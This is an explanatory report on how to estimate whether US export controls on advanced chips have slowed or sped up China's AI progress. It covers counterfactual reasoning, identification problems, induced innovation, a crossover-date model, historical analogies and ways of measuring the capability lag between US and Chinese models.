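# Methods for Estimating Whether Technology Denial Slows or Speeds a Rival's AI Progress

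## What technology denial is and what its effect would mean

Technology denial means deliberately keeping a rival from obtaining goods, equipment, services or knowledge. Governments do it mostly through export controls, laws that forbid companies to send certain products, software or know-how abroad without a licence. In the best-known current case, the United States has tried since 2018 to keep China from making or buying the most advanced computer chips. Since October 2022 it has aimed that effort at Chinese artificial intelligence in particular.

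Neither China's lag behind the United States nor its progress is enough on its own to show what the controls did, since China might have lagged anyway and might have progressed faster without them. People who think the controls work cite the lag, and people who think they have backfired cite the progress.

Papers for and against export controls agree on more than their titles suggest. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, grants that Chinese labs have built capable systems but argues that the labs deploy them late, as the controls were meant to ensure. Castro (2026), who heads a think tank whose supporters include corporations, grants in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the controls "created friction, delayed projects" but argues that they also pushed China to build its own industry.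 The two papers mainly disagree about how China would have developed without the controls.

### Chips, machines and models

An advanced AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory placed beside the processor to keep it supplied with data.

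US rules grade these chips by "total processing performance". Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two. Multiplying 312 by the 16 bits gives a score of 4,992. The October 2022 rule applied to chips that both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore cut the data links of two chips to 400 gigabytes per second, left their AI computing performance essentially unchanged, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800 until the rules changed a year later.

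Chipmaking equipment is a separate target. The hardest machine to replace prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost over $100 million each. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, which can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, but a manufacturer can split a pattern into several exposures. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used this method to make the advanced processor in a 2023 Huawei phone.

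Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A lab can get those answers over the internet, so chip controls do not block distillation directly. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese advances that had left American policymakers with a choice of direction. The same month, the American AI company Anthropic called for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). People can therefore cite a narrowing gap to argue for either more denial or less.

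### The main US measures

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the rules. Some apply to everyone in China, and others to organisations on the Entity List, which may receive US technology only under licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes most of the measures up to August 2025, and government notices record the later ones.

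- 2018–19: Washington presses the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, and the Dutch government does so.
- October 2018: the United States restricts trade with the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua after charges of intellectual-property theft, an early entry in *US Restrictions Timeline*.
- May 2019: Huawei goes on the Entity List. The original stated reason, CSIS recounts, was its sale of technology to Iran in violation of US sanctions.
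- May 2020: BIS extends the controls to foreign firms that use US technology to make chips for Huawei.
- December 2020: SMIC goes on the Entity List.
- October 2022: BIS imposes China-wide controls on advanced chips and on equipment for making them.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800 and revises the equipment rules.
- December 2024: BIS adds 140 organisations to the Entity List and sets the first China-wide limits on high-bandwidth memory, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes.
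- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. In May the new administration drops it.
- April 2025: Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, now needs a licence, as Caixin Global (2025) records. In August BIS approves sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List controls to affiliates of listed firms. It suspends the rule in November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the pause to 10 January 2027.
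- January 2026: BIS stops presuming denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips and reviews each application, with shipments capped at half of US volume (Federal Register (2026) carries the text).
- May 2026: guidance from BIS (2026) confirms that Chinese-headquartered firms need licences for chips at their overseas units too.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips in data centres anywhere that supply "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.

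BIS (2026) said the last of these was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip rules by renting chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 2,400 A100s.

As the list shows, the controls have loosened as well as tightened, so "the effect of the controls" is meaningful only if one specifies which controls are meant and what they are being compared with.

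### The effect as a difference

Let *Y* be some measure of the rival's position, such as the number of advanced chips it has or the score of its best model. The effect of denial at date *t* is then

Effect(*t*) = *Y*(with denial, *t*) − *Y*(without denial, *t*)

The effect of denial is the rival's actual progress by a given date minus the progress it would have made by then without the denial. A negative number means that denial slowed the rival, and a positive number means that it backfired and left the rival further ahead. Only the actual progress ever happens, so nobody will ever observe the counterfactual, however good the intelligence on China becomes. Medical researchers have the same problem with any single patient, and they solve it by comparing hundreds of people given a drug with hundreds given a placebo, which is impossible here because there is only one China.

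People often substitute something they can observe for the missing term, which is how far the rival would have advanced without denial. A before-and-after comparison uses the rival's own past, which makes almost any policy in a fast-moving field look like a failure, because everybody's models are better than they were in 2018. The gap with the United States is no better a substitute, because the same gap could appear whether controls slowed the rival or sped it up. Suppose Chinese models are nine months behind. The controls slowed China by six months if its models would otherwise have been three months behind, but sped it up by six months if they would have been fifteen months behind.

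AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) is unusual in stating openly what would have happened without the controls, at least for chipmaking. It argues that without American pressure, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, and the Chinese state would have invested heavily. SMIC would now make more advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel, second only to TSMC. In reality, Huawei was set to produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to the US Commerce Secretary, while China had legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024.

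The first step of that reasoning is solid because it concerns a specific machine and a specific blocked sale. Each later step is a guess about what firms and officials would have done. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines and still trail TSMC, so second place for SMIC was far from certain. Still, setting out the guesses in steps lets other people check and correct them.

### Choosing the quantity to estimate

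An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. To define one for technology denial, researchers have to specify an outcome, a date and an alternative policy. Changing any of these can change the size of the effect, and even whether denial slows or speeds the rival's progress.

The effect of the controls depends on which outcome is measured. AI Frontiers concludes that they badly hurt Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese firms out of the market for AI data centres abroad, but did "not really" hold back the quality of Chinese models. The effect on deployment, meaning running models for large numbers of users, is less clear. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. Yet media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle.

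AI Frontiers' verdict on models deserves less confidence than its verdict on chipmaking. For chipmaking, it compares China with a hypothetical China that faced no controls. For models, it compares Chinese benchmark scores with American ones and finds them close. This comparison measures only the visible gap, and unrestricted Chinese labs might have been level or ahead.

The date matters because denial tends to hurt the rival early, while any gains from home-grown substitutes tend to come late. In The Cipher Brief, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security defends the controls but expects that China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. Castro's warning is about the long-term result. Both could be right if the gains from substitutes at some point overtake the losses. In that case, someone who expects the decisive years of AI to come before that point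 would favour denial, while someone who expects them later might not.

Del Sozzo and colleagues show how much depends on the alternative policy. They compared the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with the most powerful one that Nvidia could export under successive rules. With no controls, the two chips would be the same, so the ratio would be 1.

| Rules in force | US chip's advantage over the best exportable chip |
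|---|---|
| No controls | 1× |
| October 2022 rules | 3.54× |
| 2025 rules | 23.6× |
| 2025 rules after approval of the H200 | 3.54× |

The policy after the H200 approval is a sizeable restriction compared with no controls, but it lets China buy a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the best one allowed just before. These ratios compare single chips at their theoretical peak, and Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that enforcement is perfect and that China can't get a comparable chip from anyone else. The second assumption is doubtful because they rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's best chip. The ratios measure how strict the rules are, not how much computing power China has lost.

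Controls as written also differ from controls as enforced. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast compares leaky denial with tight denial, which may be the more useful comparison for a government deciding what to do next, but it doesn't estimate how fast Moonshot would move with no denial. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, likewise compares the outcomes of a transactional approach to China, robust enforcement and a path between them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, instead ask what the gap between US and Chinese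 models would be if US companies slowed down.

### Induced innovation is not yet backfire

Induced innovation is the extra research and development that denial causes in the rival country, whether or not it makes up for what the rival lost. Much of the evidence used to argue that controls have backfired shows only induced innovation. To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose that the rival's position in some year, with and without denial, would be as follows.

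| | Without denial | With denial | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chip research | $10 billion | $25 billion | +$15 billion |
| Chips made at home | 200,000 | 500,000 | +300,000 |
| Chips from abroad, legal or smuggled | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | −700,000 |
| All chips | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | −400,000 |

Denial has more than doubled both research spending and domestic production. A visitor to the rival's factories would see a boom, and company executives might truthfully credit the foreign government for it. The rival still has a third fewer chips than it would have had without denial. Denial would backfire on this measure only if the extra chips made at home outnumbered the lost imports. If the extra chips reached 900,000 a few years later while the lost imports stayed at 700,000, the effect would change from negative to +200,000 chips, with the crossover sometime in between.

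Castro's evidence belongs mostly in the first two rows. Huawei has expanded research and production, and its executives acknowledge that US policy played a part. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) offer more systematic evidence in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, which counts how often developers copied ("forked") public code repositories for language models to build on them. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards getting more out of less compute.

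Jin and colleagues rightly describe this as an association, since Chinese policy was promoting open-source software over the same years. Even if the controls caused all of it, forks measure only activity, so they do not show whether that activity replaced what the missing chips would have made possible.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Identification, in economics, means showing that a measured difference comes from the policy and not from something else. Identification is nearly as difficult as it can be for US controls on China.

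The controls targeted China, and no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Researchers can compare Chinese firms or industries with each other, but the controls were meant to affect the whole system, including firms the rules don't name. If the United States restricts one company and its orders go to a Chinese competitor, the competitor's growth is part of the effect, so that competitor is a poor baseline for measuring it.

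China was also already trying to do without foreign chips. The state set up its national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for breakthroughs in core chips. FDD uses these dates to argue that the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency. That is true, but the drive could still have sped up after 2019. The dates do weaken any before-and-after comparison, since some of the growth would have happened without the controls. The trend extends well beyond chips. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) shows that by 2025 Chinese patents were more likely to draw on science from China than from any other country.

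Stockpiling makes it hard to tell when denial began. BIS takes time to prepare new rules, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese firms may learn of them during the process and buy early. Imports then jump before a rule and collapse after it, which exaggerates the loss, while the stored chips keep labs running and hide the shortage. FDD attributes DeepSeek's well-known models to chips from before the controls or to rentals abroad, and Jin and colleagues attribute them to the H800, which was legal until October 2023. On either account, the models are weak evidence about the rules that came later.

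Leakage is continued access through smuggling, stockpiles, rented overseas computing or other suppliers. Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make roughly two million chip components, according to congressional testimony reported by The Cipher Brief. Quartz (2026) describes a gap that may have let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy advanced Nvidia chips without licences after the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. An estimate that ignores leakage will attribute the effects of weak enforcement to denial itself. Scaling the estimate up to perfect enforcement is also difficult, because stricter enforcement would give China a stronger reason to find substitutes.

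The effect of the largest measure, the October 2022 controls, is hard to isolate because ChatGPT was released less than two months later and set off a worldwide rush of money and talent into AI. Chinese labs would have grown quickly after 2022 under almost any American policy, and they would also have wanted far more chips. The boom increased both the progress that critics cite and the amount of compute that the controls could take away.

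Even China's actual computing capacity, the observable side of the comparison, is hard to measure. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 list of supercomputers in 2022, and American restrictions may have made owners more secretive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database covers 10 to 20% of China's AI computing performance.

Finally, the controls also affect the United States, so the gap between the countries can widen or narrow without any change in China. Castro argues that American companies are losing revenue and market share, but a 2024 CSIS analysis found no harm to innovation across thirty firms, according to a footnote in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Other effects favour the United States. AI Frontiers suggests that Western chipmakers would have invested less if they had faced a large SMIC. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China may also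 go to American buyers. BIS recognised this trade-off in January 2026, when it required H200 exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

Distillation links the two countries' progress even more closely. If Chinese labs learn partly from American models, a control that slowed American labs would also slow Chinese ones, and the gap might shrink while both countries ended up with weaker models than they would have had otherwise.

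## How denial could slow a rival and how it could speed one up

Denial takes away technology that a rival was using, but it also gives the rival's firms and government more reason to build substitutes. The gains tend to come later than the losses because substitutes take time to design, make and improve.

### Mechanisms that slow a rival

Denial leaves a rival with fewer of the denied goods and raises its costs, because smugglers charge for their risk and weaker substitutes need more electricity and engineering to do the same work. For an AI lab, fewer chips mean fewer experiments. How much that slows research depends on how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following AI power and assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, a lab that lost half its chips would still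 work at 71% of its old pace, and it would have to lose three-quarters of them to fall to half.

Buyers also learn from their suppliers. A chipmaker that buys a foreign machine usually gets visits from engineers who install it, repair it and work out why chips are faulty. In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu built a model in which knowledge travels with trade, and estimated it from trade figures and patent citations. In their model, US export controls sharply reduce the knowledge flowing into China and slow technological progress there. The controls also slow progress in the United States, because American R&D falls.

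Losing foreign research can hurt even a scientific leader. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) estimates that cutting the United States off from foreign knowledge would reduce its innovation productivity by 46%, counting government-funded papers that have yet to lead to a patent. No chip rule cuts off knowledge nearly so completely, so the figure indicates how much countries depend on each other, not how much the current controls hurt China.

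The rival also spends money and engineers' time rebuilding what it could have bought. If a country spends $10 billion developing a machine that was already on sale abroad, the full amount appears as R&D in its statistics, but the world gains no new kind of machine and the engineers have not worked on anything else.

### Mechanisms that speed a rival up

Scarcity can steer inventors towards the scarce input. Economists study this in the theory of directed technical change. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates two forces. The price effect draws inventors to scarce inputs, because users will pay more to save on something expensive, while the market-size effect draws them to abundant inputs, because more people can use the invention.

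Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily users switch between inputs when relative prices change. Suppose the supply of chips halves relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 0.5, switching is hard, so the relative price of chips quadruples, relative spending on them doubles, and inventions that get more out of each chip become more profitable. If the elasticity is 2, the relative price rises by only 41%, relative spending falls by 29%, and inventors turn to other inputs.

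This theory concerns the direction of research, and more work on saving chips can mean less work on everything else. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, considers the total amount of innovation and finds that scarcity encourages it if new technology reduces the need for the scarce input, and discourages it if new technology makes that input more useful. AI research includes both kinds of technology. An algorithm that trains the same model on half the chips reduces the need for compute. A method that helps only on enormous clusters makes compute more useful, and a lab without such clusters has little reason to develop it.

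A January 2025 Brookings essay, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by teaching engineers to use limited compute well. This can be true only if Chinese labs found ways to save compute that they would have missed, or found much later, with more chips to experiment on.

Denial can also shelter the rival's own producers. According to the infant-industry argument, an industry that can't compete today might compete later if it is protected while it learns. Much of that learning comes from production itself, which economists call learning by doing. Costs fall and quality improves as a factory's total output grows. A government usually protects its own industries with tariffs, but under export controls the foreign government provides the protection by keeping its companies out of the rival's market.

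A rival's firms may not take up home production until they are forced to, even if it would eventually be profitable. The usual explanation is that a firm that bears the early losses gets only part of the benefit, because engineers change jobs and competitors copy. Customers may also be unwilling to keep buying inferior local products while they improve. China had this second problem, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The government spent decades pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, until the threat of a cut-off gave the companies their own reason to buy them.

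CSIS reports that Chinese suppliers held 10–15% of China's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, and that their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. Local suppliers can gain share simply because foreign sellers leave, so the increase is weak evidence of quality. CSIS thinks the gains probably come from equipment for older types of chip. The theoretical results in *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) are similarly mixed: a sanction on a supply-chain choke point draws less productive firms into the market, and it backfires in the long run unless nearly all firms, old and new, cooperate with it.

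A foreign threat can also persuade a government to spend more. CSIS puts public funding for China's chip drive at about $150 billion so far. The drive began before the controls, so denial caused at most part of that spending.

### A model of the crossover date

A small model shows how these gains and losses combine. Let one month of progress be what the rival would achieve in a month without denial. From the start, denial costs the rival *L* months of progress a year. After a delay of *D* years, home-made substitutes and efficiency research begin to add *G* months a year. The effect of denial after *t* years is

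Effect(*t*) = −*L* × *t*, up to year *D*

Effect(*t*) = −*L* × *t* + *G* × (*t* − *D*), after year *D*

The crossover date is when the total gain equals the total loss, so that *G* × (*t* − *D*) = *L* × *t*. Solving for *t* gives

Crossover date = *G* × *D* / (*G* − *L*)

A crossover exists only if *G* is larger than *L*. If substitutes never add more each year than denial takes away, the rival never makes up the lost ground.

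In an invented example, denial sets a rival back 4 months a year, and after a delay of 4 years it also starts to produce a gain of 6 months a year. After four years the rival is 16 months behind where it would have been without denial. It then recovers a net 2 months a year and catches up in year 12. In year 8 it is advancing faster than it would have without denial but is still 8 months behind. An observer who looked only at its speed that year would wrongly conclude that denial had already backfired.

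The table changes the invented numbers to show what moves the date.

| Case | Loss per year (*L*) | Delay (*D*) | Gain per year (*G*) | Furthest behind | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 months | 4 years | 6 months | 16 months | Year 12 |
| More complex technology | 4 months | 8 years | 6 months | 32 months | Year 24 |
| Larger home market | 4 months | 4 years | 8 months | 16 months | Year 8 |
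| Foreign substitutes halve the loss only | 2 months | 4 years | 6 months | 8 months | Year 6 |
| Foreign substitutes halve the loss and the gain | 2 months | 4 years | 3 months | 8 months | Year 12 |
| Faster-moving frontier | 4 months | 4 years | 4 months | 16 months | Never |

A complex technology lengthens the delay, because a rival may have to master lenses, light sources and materials before it has a working machine. A large home market increases the gain, because producers learn from making more units and spread their research costs over more sales.

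Foreign substitutes soften the loss, but they also take sales from local producers, so the crossover may come sooner, come at the same time or disappear. Other suppliers don't always fill the gap. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* that after a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses, affected Chinese firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55.4%.

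The gain is smaller when the frontier moves fast, because a substitute for last year's import is worth less when this year's is much better. But denial might itself slow the frontier. In the economic model in *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, American chipmakers lose Chinese revenue and therefore cut R&D. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, the study of thirty firms mentioned earlier, found no substantial sign of this.

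The model leaves out copying, which could matter a great deal in AI. In Gan's model, the follower's progress is its own research plus a fixed share of the gap between it and the leader. Falling further behind leaves more to copy, which makes up for part of the loss. Suppose, in the starting case above, that copying is fast enough to halve any shortfall within a year. The rival is then never more than about 5 months behind its no-denial path, and the crossover comes after about five and a half years instead of twelve. The rival's eventual gain from denial also shrinks, to about 3 months, because a rival closer to the leader has less to copy. Strong copying therefore makes denial less likely either to succeed or to backfire seriously.

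In Gan's illustrative example, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its progress from copying, and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, while halving the rate of copying adds 2.9. Chip controls mainly affect research capacity, so if the real proportions are similar, the controls act on the less important source of Chinese progress. But these proportions are hypothetical, and nobody has measured *L*, *D* or *G* for Chinese AI either.

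### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

The best evidence for the infant-industry argument comes from the Napoleonic Wars (1803–15), when France tried to block British goods from entering continental Europe. Smugglers shifted to southern routes, so British cotton yarn became much harder to bring into northern France but only slightly harder to bring into the south. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) used this difference to test whether protection from British yarn led French regions to mechanise their spinning.

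In a 2015 working paper, Juhász calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department, or administrative district, before and during the wars. She compared the increase in each department's effective distance from London with its growth in spindles, the parts of a spinning machine that twist the thread. Spindles across the French Empire rose from 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812, and growth was striking along the English Channel. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of protection among departments predicted an increase in spindles per head about equal to the 1812 average. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern.

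The advantage outlasted the war. For each extra spindle that protection had produced by 1812, a department had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Departments with these extra spindles also had higher industrial output per head in 1860, though the difference later faded. France as a whole went from being a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter.

The long-run estimates are less reliable than the wartime ones. In the smaller long-run sample, the statistical link between the blockade and 1812 capacity is generally weaker than the usual rule of thumb requires, though Juhász gives reasons to trust the results. France also kept tariffs after the war. Mills in parts of the south went bankrupt while northern ones multiplied, so some of the regional difference may reflect where spinning took place rather than how much France did overall.

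For chips, the main problem with the analogy is that the blockade kept out yarn, which competed with what French spinners made but was a raw material for French weavers. Huawei, whose chips compete with Nvidia's, is in the position of the spinners, while DeepSeek, which needs chips to make its models, is in the position of the weavers. Evidence that the spinners flourished can't show that the weavers did too.

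Spinning technology was also far easier to copy than an EUV machine, which is much more expensive and complex. An early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and by 1789 France had blueprints, British engineers and hundreds of English-style machines.

Britain practised technology denial in these years, banning the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. In 1790, France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. Juhász thinks the ban helped to hold France back by keeping out practical know-how. The ban is the part of the episode that most resembles modern export controls, and it counts as evidence that denial slows a rival.

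Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that people should be careful about applying her result today, because multinational companies now move technology and workers around the world easily. That warning applies less to chips than to most goods, because export controls are meant to stop those movements. She also said that infant-industry arguments work only for countries behind the frontier, as China is in chipmaking.

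### Rare earths after China's 2010 quotas

China's restrictions on rare earths are closer to the chip controls, because they denied other countries an input. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use in magnets, catalysts and batteries. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, and the quotas lasted until 2015.

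Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, ranked manufacturing industries by how much rare earth they needed and how hard it was to replace, then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more patents on using rare earths efficiently or doing without them, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Exposed industries inside China, where rare earths stayed plentiful, showed no significant gain in either. The surge in patents disappeared after China lifted the quotas, which makes it more likely that scarcity was the cause.

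These results show that exposed industries gained relative to other industries, but not whether their countries gained from the cut-off. To answer that, Alfaro and colleagues put directed technical change into a model of world trade. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution run from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles, so scarcity steered research towards rare earths in the industries that relied on them most. In the model, the restrictions lowered GDP outside China by between 0.013% and 0.029%. With technology held fixed, the losses were about three times as large, so innovation offset around two-thirds of the loss. The affected countries still ended up slightly poorer than they would have been without the quotas, so by that measure the quotas induced innovation but did not backfire.

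Car makers had an easier problem than AI labs. They could switch to ordinary ferrite magnets and accept about 30% more weight, but a lab can't train a frontier model without a great deal of compute. The companies looking for alternatives included Toyota and Hitachi, which were already world leaders and could still buy everything else they needed. Their competitors outside China faced the same shortage, while Chinese labs compete with American labs that can buy the best chips freely.

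The episode may still show which responses come first. Companies announced plans to cut their use of rare earths as early as 2010, but new mines outside China took years to reach the market and then ran below planned capacity. Research into efficient algorithms resembles cutting use, and building a chip industry resembles opening mines, so the two could have very different delays in the crossover model.

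### The pattern each mechanism predicts

Several of the mechanisms, both slowing and speeding, reduce a rival's imports. Its R&D spending rises when it invents something better, but also when it copies technology it could otherwise have bought. Product quality, capability lag and compute are better indicators of whether denial slows or speeds a rival's progress. The table gives the predicted change in each outcome compared with no denial.

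| Mechanism | Imports | R&D | Product quality | Capability lag | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows: scarcer, dearer inputs | Fall, at higher prices | Little change | Falls where weaker parts replace better ones | Widens early | Falls |
| Slows: lost learning from suppliers and collaborators | Machines and services fall | Fewer foreign partners | Faults take longer to fix | Widens gradually | Home-made supply grows slowly |
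| Slows: fewer experiments | No direct change | Fewer and smaller training runs | Models improve more slowly | Widens | Less available for research |
| Slows: money diverted to rebuilding | Fall | Spending rises, mostly on copies | Matches older foreign goods | Widens | Less for each dollar spent |
| Speeds: directed technical change towards substitutes | Stay low even if denial ends | Rises for the denied goods | Catches up with the denied goods | Widens, then narrows | Home-made supply eventually exceeds lost imports |
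| Speeds: protected market and learning by doing | Stay low even if denial ends | Rises at local producers | Improves as total output grows | Narrows late | Rises as unit costs fall |
| Speeds: extra state funds | Purchases of permitted machines rise | Public spending rises | Improves if capable firms get the money | Narrows late, if at all | Rises once new factories work |
| Speeds: research into efficiency | Little change | Shifts towards saving compute | Same quality from fewer chips | Narrows soonest | Little change in chips, more from each |

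## Measuring how far the rival has got

An estimate of denial's effect on a rival can be no more accurate than its measure of the rival's progress. For Chinese AI, people mostly use the capability lag, the time between one country reaching a level of AI capability and the other reaching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. Part of that spread comes from differences between models, but in July the lags estimated from two indexes differed by nearly four months for the same model.

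### Combining benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is a set of test tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Once every good model scores close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer rank them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score is then

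Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 155 should score 73%.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so Epoch AI estimates them together by finding the values that most closely reproduce every score in its collection. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no benchmark, but Epoch AI can still place them on the same scale because models from the years between share some benchmarks with each.

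Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index began, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, and old scores shift slightly as new results come in.

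The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a simpler version without slopes. It estimates each task's difficulty and gives equal weight to cyberattacks, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The formula also shows why a gap in percentages can mislead. If two models stay five points apart, at 145 and 150 they score 27% and 50% on the invented benchmark, a difference of 23 percentage points. At 160 and 165 they score 88% and 95%, a difference of only 7 percentage points, although the weaker model has not caught up.

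Newspapers often quote gaps of this kind. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the Chinese shortfall was 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October. If the underlying tests have a maximum score, as most do, some of that fall may only reflect both countries' models getting close to it.

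### From scores to months

Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score so far and counting back to the last day when the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, fourteen months after OpenAI released it.

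Measured this way, the lag grows by one day every day until a Chinese lab releases something better, and then it drops. The lag measured the week after a big Chinese release will be much shorter than the lag measured the week before, so averages over time are safer than single readings.

Epoch AI measures a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the rival's present level. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking lag, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the rival improves as fast as the leader did. Suppose the rival is 7 points behind and the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for the frontier after September 2024. The backward-looking lag is six months. If the rival gains only 10 points a year, the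 forward-looking lag is more than eight months.

Denial that slows the rival's growth lengthens the forward lag immediately but the backward lag only over the following months, so the forward lag is more useful for judging a recent control. But the forward lag is a forecast, and people who disagree about the controls will also disagree about the forecast.

Even the backward lag needs a rule for comparing models, because labs release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. One method, bracketing, finds the American models that scored just below and just above the Chinese one and uses their release dates to set limits on the lag. Another method fits a trend line through each country's best models and measures the time between the lines. Trend lines are less sensitive to any one release, but they can hide a sudden change in pace, which is what a researcher would look for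 after the controls change.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to twelve months that had reassured American policymakers might have collapsed. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but the newer Fable 5 on only 12.

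Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 57 on the company's Intelligence Index, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. scaling01 calculated the backward lag on that index and on ECI.

| Index | Bracketing | Trend lines | If the trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months | China overtakes in late 2027 |
| ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months | China does not catch up |

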